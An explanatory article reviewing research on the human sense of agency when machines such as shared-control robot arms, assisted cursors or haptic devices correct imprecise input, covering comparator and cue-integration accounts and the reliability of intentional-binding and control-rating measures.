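# Sense of agency when a machine corrects imprecise human input

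## Machine correction of imprecise input and the sense of agency

The sense of agency is the experience of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. Most experiments on it use very simple acts. A person presses a key, a tone sounds a moment later, and nobody else could have caused it. Outside the laboratory, people often act through machines, some of which alter a command before carrying it out. Input correction is any such change that makes a person's command better serve the goal the machine attributes to them. It tends to improve results, but its effect on the experience of control is much less clear.

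A person with a tremor might use a joystick to steer a robot arm toward a cup. The shaking hand sends a wavering command, and the machine straightens the path so that the gripper closes around the cup. The person picked the goal, began the movement and kept it going, while the machine supplied the accuracy. Most people would probably credit both. But how much control the person feels can differ from how much they have, meaning how far outcomes depend on what they do or intend. Moore (2016), in *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?*, gives the example of pedestrian-crossing buttons. Many do nothing because timers run the lights, yet people press them and rarely notice. These people feel control they don't have, whereas the person using the robot arm could also make the opposite error and feel little control despite doing much of the work.

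### Four forms of correction

In *I did that! Measuring Users' Experience of Agency in their own Actions*, Coyle, Moore and colleagues (2012) had people move a mouse while the computer pulled the cursor toward targets on the screen.

In *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015) tested a form of computer assistance that discarded some of a person's commands but never added any. Participants steered a moving white dot toward a square in one corner of a screen, pressing a left or right key to turn it ten degrees per press. On assisted trials, if the dot was already heading within 90 degrees of the square, the program ignored any press that would have turned it further away and carried out the rest. Otherwise, it carried out every press.

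Roboticists more often mix the two commands, an arrangement they call shared control or shared autonomy. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, used a common version of the rule on a robot arm that participants steered with a joystick:

output = α × robot command + (1 − α) × user command

The robot share, α, ranges from 0 (only the person steers) to 1 (only the machine steers). The system's robot command directed the gripper in a straight line to the object.

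Suppose the cup is straight ahead and the shaking hand points the joystick 37 degrees to the right of it. In (rightward, forward) coordinates, the robot command is (0, 1) and the user command is (0.6, 0.8). With α = 0.5, the output is (0.3, 0.9), which points about 18 degrees to the right of the cup. With α = 0.75, it is (0.15, 0.95), which points 9 degrees to the right. The higher α makes the path straighter, but it also increases the angle between the hand's command and the arm's movement from 18 degrees to 28.

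Collier and colleagues mixed only the direction of movement. Even at α = 1, the person set the arm's speed with the joystick until the gripper was nearly at the object, and the arm stopped if the person let go. The 24 participants came from the general population, and Collier and colleagues warn against applying the results directly to disabled users. The tremor in the example is therefore an illustration, not a case from their study.

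A machine can also push the user's hand. In *Effect of External Force on Agency in Physical Human-Machine Interaction*, Endo, Fröhner and colleagues (2020) asked 22 people to move a motorised handle to one of three targets. In some blocks of trials the motors pushed the handle toward the correct target, and in others toward a wrong one. The push began 200 milliseconds after the movement started, lasted 300 milliseconds and peaked at 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water. People feel this kind of correction in their skin and muscles, and they can resist it. *Trust in haptic assistance* lists the freedom to overrule the machine as one advantage of guidance by touch.

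People can therefore perceive corrections in quite different ways. When a key press is deleted, they see a dot fail to turn. When a command is blended, they see an arm veer away from where the joystick points, and they can feel a shove without looking. In the studies by Wen, Collier and Endo, the computer knew the target in advance, so it didn't have to do the hardest part of the job, which is working out what the person wants. A kitchen robot has to guess which cup the person is reaching for. Collier and colleagues note that many shared-control systems raise α as the machine's confidence in its guess grows. If the machine were confident about the wrong cup, it would pull a steady hand off course, adding an error to accurate input.

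### Feeling and judgement

If the person holding the cup is asked whether they were in control, their considered answer is a judgement of agency. Before the question, they already had what Synofzik, Vosgerau and Voss (2013), in *The experience of agency*, call the feeling of agency, an automatic registration, without concepts or reflection, of whether one is the agent. Moore likens this feeling to a background buzz that people hardly notice while it lasts.

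The feeling of agency and the judgement of agency can differ. In Moore's example, someone alone in a room flicks a light switch and a radio unexpectedly comes on. The sound does not feel like the effect of the flick, but because nobody else is present, the person concludes that they must have caused it.

Researchers measure the feeling of agency mostly through timing judgements, especially intentional binding, the tendency to perceive a voluntary action and its effect as closer in time than they were. They measure the judgement of agency with control ratings, in which people rate on a numbered scale how much control they felt. An experiment that uses only ratings therefore doesn't measure the feeling. There is also less evidence that the two levels work separately than the distinction's popularity suggests. *The Senses of Agency and Ownership* (2018), a review, found wide theoretical support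 for the distinction but only one experiment on how the two levels interact.

### The comparator model: loss through mismatch

The comparator model bases the sense of agency on how the brain controls movement. A goal gives rise to a motor command. The brain sends the command to the muscles and uses a copy of it, the efference copy, to predict how the movement will look and feel. This prediction helps the brain correct errors quickly, since sensory feedback arrives late. According to the model, the same prediction also produces the sense of agency. The brain compares it with the feedback, and a match makes the event feel self-caused, while a mismatch weakens that feeling. Moore cites tickling as evidence for the model, since people's own touch feels fainter to them than somebody else's.

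This is a problem for the robot arm, because if the hand pushes 37 degrees to the right, the brain should expect the arm to go there, but the machine sends it somewhere else. The better the correction, the larger the mismatch. Collier and colleagues propose using the angle between the commanded and executed directions (18 or 28 degrees in the example) as a running estimate of how much feeling of agency the person is losing.

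The predicted loss of agency occurs only if the person notices the mismatch, and people often don't. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (Limerick, Coyle and Moore, 2014) describes an experiment by Farrer and colleagues in which people moved a cursor with a joystick and attributed the movement to another agent when it deviated by more than 50 degrees. By that standard, the person in the example would still attribute the movement to themselves under either blend, though their feeling of agency could weaken. In *Noisy visual feedback training impairs detection of self-generated movement error*, participants who had trained with noisy visual feedback were afterwards more ready to accept distorted movements as their own. This is a guess, but someone whose hand always shakes may likewise overlook corrections that a steady-handed person would notice.

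Tremor also complicates the argument for a loss of agency, which assumes that the error was already in the command when the brain copied it. If the shaking enters later, the brain predicts a straight path, and the machine's straightened path matches that prediction better than the raw one would have, so the comparator model implies a gain in the sense of agency. Wen, Collier and Endo did not recruit people with tremor, so their experiments cannot show whether correction produces a loss or a gain in this case.

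### Inference from success: gain through results

A person can also reason backwards from the result: "If I had been in control, the dot would have reached the square. It did, so I was in control." Wen and colleagues call this goal-directed inference. It is logically invalid, but it works well enough as a rule of thumb when people seldom succeed without control. Input correction makes it less reliable because it is designed to help people succeed without that control.

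A related idea comes from the psychologist Daniel Wegner, who held that people infer that they caused an act when a thought came before it, the thought matched the act, and there was no other plausible cause. In one of Wegner's experiments, which Synofzik and colleagues describe, participants kept still while another person's arms moved where their own would normally appear. When they heard an instruction before each movement, they reported a sense of control over the other person's arms. They had sent no command to their own muscles, so the brain had no efference copy to use. Wegner's third condition matters for machines because a helper that people know about is another plausible cause. People should therefore take credit for a corrected success most readily when they do not know that anything helped them, and Wen and colleagues did not tell their participants about the assistance.

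Success can raise people's ratings of control even if their actions hardly change. In *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency*, Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe (2018) had people steer a dot to a target that switched unpredictably between white and blue. The target's colour when the dot arrived decided whether the trial counted as a success, so participants did almost the same thing in successful and failed trials. They still reported more control after the successes.

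When a machine corrects errors, the comparator model and inference from success make opposite predictions about the sense of agency. Wen and colleagues built their dot task around this conflict. When the computer ignores wrong key presses, the result improves but the link between press and response weakens. Ratings of agency should therefore fall if people judge by the link and rise if they judge by the result.

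Schreiner, Neszmélyi and colleagues (2025) used an even simpler task in *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency*. In each of two experiments, sixteen participants aimed at a target with one quick pen stroke, with their arm hidden under a cloak and the cursor invisible. The target then turned green for a hit or red for a miss, but on some trials the colour was false. After some of the trials, participants rated how responsible they felt for the colour, from 0 to 100. A false green amounts to an invisible input correction, because the hand misses but the screen shows a hit. Under the comparator model, a bad stroke should make the brain expect a miss, so participants should feel less responsible for a false green than for an accurate red. Instead, they gave high ratings for green and low ratings for red, and the quality of the stroke had little or no effect.

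Schreiner and colleagues conclude that the brain compares feedback directly with the goal and that the theory does not need predictions. This goes further than their data, because they do not know whether participants noticed their own misses, and hiding the arm and the cursor removed most of the feedback that participants could have compared with a prediction. They hid both on purpose, since a visible cursor would have made the theories harder to tell apart. Their second experiment partly answers the objection, as misses of 80 to 120 pixels, beside a target only 60 pixels wide, gave much the same pattern. But they acknowledge that a tendency to take credit for good outcomes would also produce these ratings, and ratings measure only the judgement of agency. A correction that people can watch as it happens, such as a robot arm veering off, is a harder test for any theory based on goals alone.

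### Combining the cues

Synofzik and colleagues think each side explains half of the sense of agency. Comparing predictions with feedback cannot yield a full judgement of agency, because the judgement also depends on beliefs and circumstances. Inference after the fact comes too late to produce the immediate feeling of agency, and it requires too much intelligence, since even crickets can tell sensations they cause from external ones. In their two-step account, sensorimotor cues, including the comparison, first produce the feeling. The judgement then combines the feeling with background beliefs, context and knowledge of the situation.

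On this account, a person's feeling of agency and their judgement of agency can differ when a machine corrects their movement. The feeling may weaken as the arm veers off, while the judgement stays high because the cup is in the gripper and nobody has mentioned any assistance. Or the movement may feel smooth throughout, but the person credits the machine because they know from the manual that it makes corrections.

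What the two-step account leaves open is how much each cue counts. Moore and Fletcher (2012), in *Sense of agency in health and disease*, borrow an answer from research on perception, where people who judge an object's size by sight and touch rely more on whichever sense is less noisy. A cue's reliability is the inverse of its variance σ², and its weight is its share of the total reliability:

weight of cue i = (1/σᵢ²) / (sum of 1/σ² over all cues)

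A made-up case shows how this could turn a loss into a gain. Take two cues to control in the dot task: how well the dot's turns match the key presses, and how well the trial went. Without correction the match alone would earn a rating of 9 out of 10 and the poor result a 3. With correction the figures swap, because some presses now do nothing but the dot gets home. Let the match have a variance of 1 and the result a variance of 4, so that their weights are 0.8 and 0.2. Correction then lowers the combined rating from 7.8 to 4.2. Now make the dot respond so late that people can barely tell which press turned it, and let the variance of the match rise to 16. The weights become 0.2 and 0.8, and the same correction raises the rating from 4.2 to 7.8. (A delay would also worsen the match itself, which the example leaves out.)

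Cue integration thus predicts that machine correction reduces the sense of agency when people can follow their own commands closely and increases it when they cannot. Moore and Fletcher expect the body's own motor signals to outweigh outside cues ordinarily, and outside cues to dominate as those signals become unreliable. They describe their evidence as convincing but indirect. In one experiment they rely on, priming people with the coming effect altered their timing judgements more when the movement was not under their own control. Schreiner and colleagues raise a stronger objection, that no result can refute the theory if a theorist may set the comparison's weight to zero whenever the data go against it. To answer this, experimenters have to fix the reliabilities beforehand. Wen and colleagues came close to doing so when they set the dot's delay to 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds.

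Results from real and simulated machines are mixed. Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022), in *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, review studies in which automation lowered the sense of agency and others in which it raised it. *Deceleration Assistance Mitigated the Trade-off Between Sense of Agency and Driving Performance* (2021) suggests that the effect depends partly on whether the machine's action matches the person's intention. Drivers kept their sense of agency when automatic braking did what they were already trying to do, but people seldom credit themselves with a better performance if the feedback differs greatly from what they intended.

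The split between control and the experience of control makes it hard to measure how much a machine helps a person by how much the person can do. One formal measure of this kind is empowerment, the largest amount of information, in bits, that a person's actions can carry into the future state of the world. Its definition has no term for experience, which leaves open whether empowerment should count control that the person does not experience as their own.

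## How the sense of agency is measured and how far the measures can be trusted

Researchers rely on timing judgements and control ratings to find out whether a corrected action still feels like the person's own. Timing judgements are less direct, but they give people less opportunity to answer as they think they should. Most evidence on the feeling of agency comes from people's errors in judging when events happened, and psychologists disagree about what causes those errors.

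The timing approach goes back to an experiment that Patrick Haggard, Sam Clark and Jeri Kalogeras published in 2002. People who pressed a button and heard a tone shortly afterwards perceived the press as later than it was and the tone as earlier, so the interval between them seemed shorter. When a magnetic pulse to the brain made the finger twitch instead, the shifts reversed and the interval seemed longer. Haggard called the shortening intentional binding, because it seemed to need an intention.

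### The Libet clock

The most detailed method borrows a clock from Benjamin Libet's research on when people become aware of deciding to move. In the version that Coyle and colleagues used, a small clock face sits in the middle of the screen, and its single hand goes round once every 2,560 milliseconds. A misreading of one degree therefore amounts to about 7 milliseconds. The person watches the clock and afterwards reports where the hand was when something happened. There are four kinds of trial, each in its own block and usually repeated about 40 times:

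1. The person presses a button whenever they like, nothing follows, and they report when they pressed.
2. The person presses the button, a beep follows after a fixed delay, and they report when they pressed.
3. The person does nothing, the computer plays a beep at a random moment, and they report when they heard it.
4. The person presses the button, the beep follows, and they report when they heard the beep.

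The error on each trial is the perceived time minus the actual time, so a positive error means that the event seemed late. (Coyle and colleagues define it the other way round, but their published figures only add up with this sign.) Averaging the errors in each block gives the three results:

action binding = error for the press when a beep follows − error for the press alone

outcome binding = error for the beep alone − error for the beep after a press

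total binding = action binding + outcome binding

The subtraction changes direction because the press should shift later and the beep earlier. Both shifts then count as positive.

Coyle and colleagues used this method to compare two ways of giving a command. Participants either pressed a button on a keypad or tapped the inside of their own left arm, where a contact microphone picked up the vibration. A beep followed 250 milliseconds later in both cases. Of the 21 people who took part, 18 entered the analysis. Their average errors, in milliseconds, were:

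| | Action alone | Action followed by beep | Beep alone | Beep after action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | −4.10 | 2.71 | 16.46 | −19.64 |
| Skin | 3.43 | 33.08 | 14.28 | −65.54 |

For the button, action binding is 2.71 − (−4.10) = 6.81 milliseconds and outcome binding is 16.46 − (−19.64) = 36.10 milliseconds. The paper reports a total of 42.92 milliseconds because it uses unrounded figures. For the skin, the corresponding values are 29.65 and 79.82 milliseconds, and the total is 109.47 milliseconds.

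The blocks with a single event are needed to calculate binding because people misjudge the time of a button press or a beep even when it occurs by itself. Those errors alone would have stretched the real gap of 250 milliseconds to about 271. In the blocks with both events, people's reported times put the press and the beep about 228 milliseconds apart. Binding is the difference between the 271 and 228 milliseconds, or about 43 milliseconds.

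The effect is also small for something read off a clock. On a face 100 pixels wide, the tip of the hand moves about five pixels in 43 milliseconds, so the method needs many trials. Each participant did 320 in about 70 minutes. Participants also varied widely. The standard deviation of total binding for the button was 67 milliseconds, which is larger than the average. Still, 15 of the 18 participants showed more binding with the skin than with the button.

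Coyle and colleagues conclude that people experience more agency when they tap their skin than when they press a button. This conclusion assumes that more binding means more agency, and they didn't ask participants how much control they felt. People also feel a tap on the arm in both the arm and the finger, a difference from pressing a button that has no obvious connection to control. If the brain uses touch to work out when events happened, the extra sensation might change binding by itself.

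### Estimating or reproducing the interval

The clock is a poor choice when people need their eyes for something else, such as watching a cursor or a robot arm. Interval estimation leaves their eyes free because they only have to estimate the time between an action and its outcome. Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2023), in *No Evidence in Favour of the Existence of 'Intentional' Binding*, told participants that the delay between a key press and a tone never exceeded a second, and asked them to estimate it as a number from 1 to 1,000 milliseconds. The actual delays were 150, 450 and 750 milliseconds. Few people know what 450 milliseconds feels like, so experimenters usually begin with practice trials, often with feedback on the true length.

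Estimation takes one block per condition instead of four, so it is practical for comparing several levels of assistance. However, researchers cannot tell from a single interval estimate whether the action seemed later or the outcome earlier. Coyle and colleagues consider estimation less robust than the clock method, and better for comparing conditions than for measuring how much binding occurs in any one of them.

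In interval reproduction, people hold down a key for as long as they think the interval lasted. *Intentional Binding* (Gutzeit, Weller and colleagues, 2023) used this method, so participants didn't have to think in milliseconds. However, starting and stopping a key press takes time, which adds proportionally more to a short interval than to a long one.

People also pull their answers toward the middle of the range. In an online experiment reported in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense of Agency* (Le, Burke and Bayliss, 2026), participants reproduced intervals of 600, 800 and 1,000 milliseconds as 740, 770 and 820 on average, which reduced a spread of 400 milliseconds to 80. This is harmless if it affects every condition equally, but it can shrink a difference between conditions, and a single raw error is weak evidence about agency.

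### Asking people directly

Control ratings need no precise moment of action, so they suit tasks in which a person acts continuously for several seconds, such as steering a robot arm. Their weakness is that researchers ask different questions and treat the answers as equivalent. Le and colleagues asked how much control people felt over the outcome, on a slider from 1 to 100. Gutzeit and colleagues asked how responsible people felt for a change of colour. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, asked to what extent people felt they had caused a character to move, on a scale from 0 to 4. The answers to these questions can differ. For example, someone who knocks over a glass caused the spill, and may accept responsibility for it, without having been in control.

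People also do not reliably give a rating of zero when they have no control. In one of Le and colleagues' conditions, participants watched a circle stop growing by itself and could do nothing to affect it, yet they rated their control at 32 out of 100 on average. In Gutzeit and colleagues' first experiment, people who only watched a shape change colour rated their responsibility at 11 out of 100. A rating of 60 is therefore hard to interpret on its own, but a change in rating can be meaningful when the same people answer the same question under two conditions.

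People rate their agency after they have seen the result, and Oishi and colleagues found that success alone can raise these ratings. A machine can therefore raise them just by helping people succeed. Asking people is still the most direct way to learn how they judge their agency.

### Does binding depend on intention?

If binding shows how much people feel that an action is their own, it should depend on something that separates their own actions from other events. Intention is the obvious candidate. The 2002 experiment seemed to confirm that intention matters, but a twitch from a magnetic pulse differs from a voluntary press in other ways. For example, people know when they are about to press a button, whereas the twitch comes without warning. Kong and colleagues describe a 2015 study in which Marc Buehner replaced the pulse with a machine that pressed the key with the participant's finger.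 Binding was weaker than for voluntary presses, but it didn't disappear.

Suzuki and colleagues (2019), in *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action*, tried to remove intention without changing what people saw and felt. Participants wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a virtual hand and a button. In the active condition, the virtual hand followed their real hand as they pressed. In the "fake" condition, their real hand stayed still while they watched the virtual hand press the button, and a stimulator on their finger supplied the touch. In the no-hand condition, the button went down by itself. Each time, a tone followed, and participants estimated the interval between the button going down and the tone.

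Active and fake presses produced the same amount of binding, and both produced more than the button that moved alone. A post by a member of the team, NeuroBanter's *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019), adds that people in a follow-up experiment felt more agency in the active condition than in the fake one. Their sense of agency therefore differed between the two conditions, although binding, the supposed measure of it, did not. Suzuki and colleagues concluded that the brain pulls together any events it takes to be causally linked, and that binding after a voluntary action is one instance of this.

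Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, defended the original view. They suspected that participants in the 2019 study had shifted their estimates so far toward the middle of the range that a real difference disappeared. To reduce this shift, their first experiment presented each interval length in its own block. The second mixed the lengths, as in the original. The third also replayed each participant's own recorded hand movements in the fake condition, as Suzuki and colleagues had done. In each experiment, the 26 participants judged the interval as shorter after an active press than after a fake one.

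That is a clear failure to replicate, though the reason is unknown. Wiesing and Zimmermann's explanation failed, because using blocks did not measurably reduce the pull toward the middle. They now tentatively suggest that the camera-based hand tracker in the original study may have made the timing of the virtual hand's movement less precise, but they haven't tested this.

Their results also don't isolate the effect of intention. In the fake condition, participants had neither an intention to press nor the sensation of their own arm moving, so the missing sensation might explain the longer estimates after a fake press. The NeuroBanter post acknowledges this limit of the original design, and the replications share it.

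Kong and colleagues (2024) dealt with this by moving the participant's real finger. In the active condition, participants pressed a key when they chose. In the passive condition, a gloved experimenter pushed the participant's finger onto the key. In both conditions, a cross disappeared from the screen beforehand to signal the coming press. In a third condition, nobody moved and one external event followed another. The outcome was a tone in one experiment and a light bulb in the other. The analysis included 43 people in each experiment.

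The average estimates from both teams, in milliseconds, show where they agree and where they don't:

| Experiment | Active press | Passive or fake press | No movement or hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiesing and Zimmermann, intervals in blocks | 271 | 335 | 308 |
| Wiesing and Zimmermann, intervals mixed | 315 | 351 | 346 |
| Wiesing and Zimmermann, own hand movements replayed | 378 | 410 | 411 |
| Kong and colleagues, tone | 287 | 303 | 336 |
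| Kong and colleagues, light | 245 | 238 | 274 |

Active presses gave shorter estimates than no movement in all five experiments. The dispute is about the conditions with a fake hand or a passively moved finger. With a fake hand, estimates were clearly longer than after an active press. With a passively moved finger, they were slightly longer in one experiment and slightly shorter in the other.

Kong and colleagues analysed these differences with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. By convention, a value above 3 is substantial evidence for a difference, and a value below 1/3 is substantial evidence against one. The comparison between active and passive presses gave 0.82 for the tone, which is inconclusive, and 0.15 for the light, which is evidence against an effect of intention. When they excluded twelve people affected by a timing error in the tone experiment,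 the value for the tone fell to 0.22, which is also evidence against an effect.

The strength of this evidence depends on how large an effect one expects. Kong and colleagues set up the test for effects on the scale of 122.5 milliseconds, the largest binding in an earlier study. According to their robustness check, the light experiment would become inconclusive if the expected scale were below 57 milliseconds. The gaps between active and fake presses in Wiesing and Zimmermann's experiments were 64, 36 and 32 milliseconds. An effect of intention of around 30 milliseconds could therefore exist despite Kong and colleagues' results, although the light experiment doesn't support one, since the difference was in the opposite direction to the one expected.

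Gutzeit and colleagues had people act voluntarily in both conditions, but first they ran a conventional comparison with 40 people. Participants either pressed a key that turned a white shape yellow after a delay, or only watched a shape appear and turn yellow. They underestimated the interval by 149 milliseconds when they had acted and by 79 milliseconds when they had only watched, which is the usual binding result.

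In the second experiment, with another 40 people, the comparison condition also included a key press. The shapes in that condition were already changing colour at random, so the change that followed the press looked as though it would have happened anyway. Participants felt responsible when they turned a white shape yellow but not when a flickering shape changed once more. Yet they underestimated the intervals by nearly the same amount in both conditions (131 and 143 milliseconds), and the Bayes factor was about 7 to 1 in favour of no difference.

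People intended to press the key in both of those conditions, so this result cannot rule out that intending a movement contributes to binding. In this experiment, binding did not change when people stopped seeing an effect as their own, and that comparison is closer to the concern with machine correction.

Attention may also explain binding. Gutzeit and colleagues describe a common model of time perception in which the brain counts pulses from an internal pacemaker. If acting draws attention away from time, people miss some pulses and the interval seems shorter. A demanding task should then increase binding, but Le and colleagues cite earlier work in which a heavier mental load reduced it. Either way, a machine that makes a task easier or more distracting could change binding without changing how much control the person has.

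Le and colleagues accept that the debate is unsettled, but cite a reasonable argument that binding remains a valid marker of agency if experimenters keep the causal link between events constant and compare voluntary action with a well-matched control. The difference in binding between the two would then be due to agency. However, the best-matched comparisons have produced the least consistent results. Researchers easily find binding between an action and its effect, but have much weaker evidence that intention adds anything to it, so many now prefer the neutral name temporal binding.

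### When the method changes the answer

The clock, estimation and reproduction tasks may not measure the same thing, although researchers often compare binding results across studies as if they did. Kong and colleagues note that binding tends to grow with longer delays when people estimate intervals but shrink when they use the clock. Wiesing and Zimmermann cite a 2022 study by Siebertz and Jansen in which binding on the clock task was uncorrelated with binding on interval estimation.

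*Method matters* (Silver, Tatler and colleagues, 2026) directly compared estimation with reproduction in two online experiments. Separate groups used each method, and the delays ran from 200 to 2,600 milliseconds, a much wider range than usual. In the first experiment, some participants pressed a key and then saw a button go down on the screen, while others watched a drawn hand press a button that then turned green. The team analysed answers from 136 people.

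The methods gave different, often opposite, patterns. People who reproduced the intervals made the shortest one much too long, and their answers became shorter relative to the true interval as the delay grew. People who typed an estimate went too low at both ends of the range and too high at 1,400 to 1,800 milliseconds. Whether an experiment would have found a difference between acting and watching also depended on the method and the delay. Estimates differed at delays of 1,000, 1,400 and 1,800 milliseconds, while reproductions differed only at 200 milliseconds.

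People also judged intervals as shorter when they watched than when they acted, which is the opposite of binding. Silver and colleagues attribute this to their control condition. The drawn hand pressed its button instantly, so the start of the interval was obvious. People who pressed a key themselves might have counted from the decision, the start of the finger's movement or the moment the key went down, and the first two would make the interval longer. The team acknowledges that a better control might have changed the results, possibly by different amounts for the two methods.

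A second experiment, with 129 people in the analysis, dropped the watching condition. Half the participants were told that a previous participant had produced the responses to their key presses. Estimation and reproduction again gave different results for the effect of this story, at 200 and 1,400 milliseconds.

The control condition was not the only problem with these experiments. The first excluded more than a third of its participants after data checks, and online timing is less exact than in a laboratory. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about what causes binding. But poor data alone would be unlikely to produce such regular and opposite curves, and the uncertainty about when an action starts applies directly to assisted movement. If a machine pulls a cursor onto a target, it may be unclear when the person's action ended. The correction could change when the action seems to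 end, and therefore the estimated interval, even if the person's sense of agency stayed the same.

### When binding and ratings disagree

Intentional binding and agency ratings need not agree, but the distinction between feeling and judgement should be able to explain their differences. Le and colleagues found that the two measures changed in opposite directions when people had a computer partner.

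Participants watched a circle grow and pressed the space bar to stop it before it turned red. The longer they waited, the fewer points they lost, but if the circle turned red they lost the maximum. They worked alone in some blocks and in others with "Bobby", a smiling avatar that could also stop the circle. The experimenters had programmed Bobby to respond on 30 per cent of trials, and only once the circle was above 80 per cent of its full size. After each trial, participants reproduced the interval between a tone, which sounded at the key press, and a change in the circle's colour, and then rated their control. The analysis used only trials on which participants had stopped the circle themselves.

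A binding score of 1 means people reproduced the interval exactly, and a lower score means they made it shorter, which indicates stronger binding.

| | Binding score, alone | Binding score, with Bobby | Control rating, alone | Control rating, with Bobby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, 123 people analysed | 0.98 | 0.91 | 68.7 | 63.5 |
| Second experiment, 102 people analysed | 0.89 | 0.84 | 71.6 | 62.0 |

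When Bobby could step in, people reported less control, but binding became stronger. In a condition of the second experiment where Bobby watched but could not act, both measures were close to their levels when people worked alone, so the ratings depended on Bobby's ability to intervene. The evidence for the change in ratings is strong, with a Bayes factor above 1,000 across the two experiments. The evidence for the change in binding is weak, with a Bayes factor of 2.31 in the first experiment and 3, the conventional threshold, for both combined.

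Le and colleagues suggest that people had more choice when Bobby was there. Working alone, they had to press or take the worst loss. With Bobby, they could have left the press to him, so pressing was more of a decision, and other research has linked a wider choice of actions with stronger binding. On this account, the ratings fell because people shared out responsibility when they reflected on it. This explanation fits the two-level view of agency, but binding could instead have responded to some difference between the blocks that was unrelated to agency. The experiments don't show which explanation is right.

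On every trial in the analysis, the participant had stopped the circle without assistance, yet ratings still dropped by 5 to 10 points. This separates the effect of having a helper available from the effect of being helped. Bobby never altered anyone's command, so the study doesn't test input correction. But in studies of assistance, part of any fall in control ratings may come from knowing that the machine could step in.

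Didion and colleagues (October 2026) studied a situation in which the computer does all the visible work. In their first study, which included 35 people in the analysis, a key press caused a beep, a synthetic voice named a direction, and then a square moved that way. People judged the interval between their key press and the beep as relatively short, and the interval between the voice and the movement as relatively long.

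The second study, with 47 people analysed, turned this into a simple game. Participants pressed a key, the voice said "left" or "right", and a ghost moved in that direction to win or lose points. In the specific condition, they chose the direction with an arrow key. In the general condition, they pressed the space bar and the computer chose at random. Binding occurred between the key press and the voice but not between the voice and the ghost's movement, and it did not depend on whether people had chosen the direction. The ratings, however, differed clearly between the two conditions. People mostly judged that they had caused the movement when they had chosen the direction, and that they had not when the computer chose it, even if the ghost won them points.

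Didion and colleagues conclude that people have no immediate feeling of agency over what a computer does on their instructions, though they can judge that they caused it. The half of this about judgement is well supported. The half about feeling is shakier, for two reasons. The interval between the voice and the movement contains no action by the participant, only one computer event followed by another, so the comparison has the same confound that Gutzeit and colleagues criticised. The analysis also used what was left of each error after a regression had removed the effect of interval length. Such leftovers average zero across the whole data set, so if one interval comes out below zero, the other will tend to come out above it. A value near zero therefore says that people judged an interval as about average in length, which is not the same as judging it correctly. (Didion and colleagues do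 report that the raw errors in their first study showed a similar pattern.)

In the game, participants with arrow keys determined where the ghost went, while those with a space bar did not. Only the ratings reflected this difference in control.

### Interpreting a change under machine correction

Suppose an engineer raises the robot share, α, from 0.25 to 0.75 on the robot arm from the earlier example, and binding between closing the gripper and a confirming beep drops by 30 milliseconds. The drop shows that people perceived the timing differently. If the delay, the movement and what people saw were the same at both settings, it would also be some evidence that they linked the command and its effect less closely in their minds. But a larger robot share usually changes all three. The arm arrives sooner and by a straighter path, and the user has less to attend to. The engineer would need a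 control condition with the same arm movements and no correction before attributing the drop to the correction.

Such a drop can still be informative despite the doubts about intention. If binding follows perceived causation, as Suzuki and colleagues think, weaker binding could mean that people saw their command as less of a cause, which is useful to know when a machine overrides commands. It would not show that they actually had less control or would report having less. Unchanged binding doesn't prove that people still felt agency either, since Gutzeit and colleagues' participants went from feeling responsible to feeling hardly responsible at all with no detectable change in binding.

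If the engineer asks for control ratings instead and they fall by ten points, the users judge themselves to be less in control. That conclusion doesn't depend on a theory of time perception. The reason for the fall is still unclear, because noticing a correction and merely knowing about one can both lower a rating. A rise is just as ambiguous, because it may reflect only better results.

Neither measure can show how much control the person actually has. To find that out, the engineer would have to vary what people command, for instance by asking them to aim for a different cup, and check whether the arm goes there.

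## Intentional-binding experiments with assisted movement

Coyle et al. and Endo et al. each measured intentional binding while a machine helped people reach a target. They came to opposite conclusions, both based on fairly weak numerical evidence. In Coyle et al.'s cursor experiment, people seemed to lose their sense of agency once a computer helped them beyond a certain point. In Endo et al.'s reaching experiment, people seemed to feel more agency when a motor pushed their hand the right way, although they did less of the work.

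### A cursor drawn toward its target

Participants in the cursor experiment moved a mouse pointer into a red square in the middle of the screen. Two green targets then appeared, one on each side, each 35 pixels wide and 810 pixels from the centre. Participants chose one, started moving when ready and clicked it as quickly and accurately as possible. A beep followed 150, 400 or 700 milliseconds later, and they estimated the delay. The experimenters had told them it could be anywhere from 50 to 950 milliseconds.

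Each time the assistance program received a new mouse position, it found the nearest target and shifted the pointer some way toward it, calculating the horizontal and vertical shifts separately. One setting controlled how the shift varied with distance from the target, and the experimenters kept it fixed. The other limited how far the program could shift the pointer at each update, and the experimenters used it to set the strength of the assistance at 0 (none), 3 (mild), 6 (medium) or 9 (high). At mild and medium strength, the program shifted the pointer only while the person was moving the mouse. At high strength, once the pointer had left the red square, it continued to the target by itself even if the person stopped moving the mouse.

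The analysis covered 24 people, one for each possible order of the four strengths. It excluded three others who had either hovered over the targets for too long or kept missing them. Each person gave 36 estimates per strength. A negative error is an underestimate, so lower values indicate stronger binding.

| Assistance | Strength | Average error (ms) | Standard deviation (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
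| None | 0 | −16.78 | 70.70 |
| Mild | 3 | −16.32 | 82.03 |
| Medium | 6 | 9.93 | 85.92 |
| High | 9 | 4.53 | 79.54 |

The only statistically significant change in binding was between mild and medium help, although Coyle and colleagues had expected binding to weaken gradually as the help increased. They concluded that a computer can help up to a certain level without affecting the sense of agency, and that there may be a "tipping point" or "sweet spot" where it helps as much as possible before people start to lose that sense.

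### The evidence for a tipping point

The overall test for any difference among the four strengths gave p = 0.05, right at the conventional threshold. The standard deviations are large compared with the 26-millisecond change, mostly because people differ in how they judge time. Everyone did all four conditions, so the relevant measure is how consistently each person's own estimates changed.

The published test statistics allow a rough calculation of this. Dividing each change by its t value gives the standard error, and about two standard errors on either side give a 95 per cent interval:

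| Step | Change in average error (ms) | Approximate 95% interval (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| None to mild | 0.5 | −26 to 27 |
| Mild to medium | 26.3 | 9 to 44 |
| Medium to high | −5.4 | −32 to 21 |

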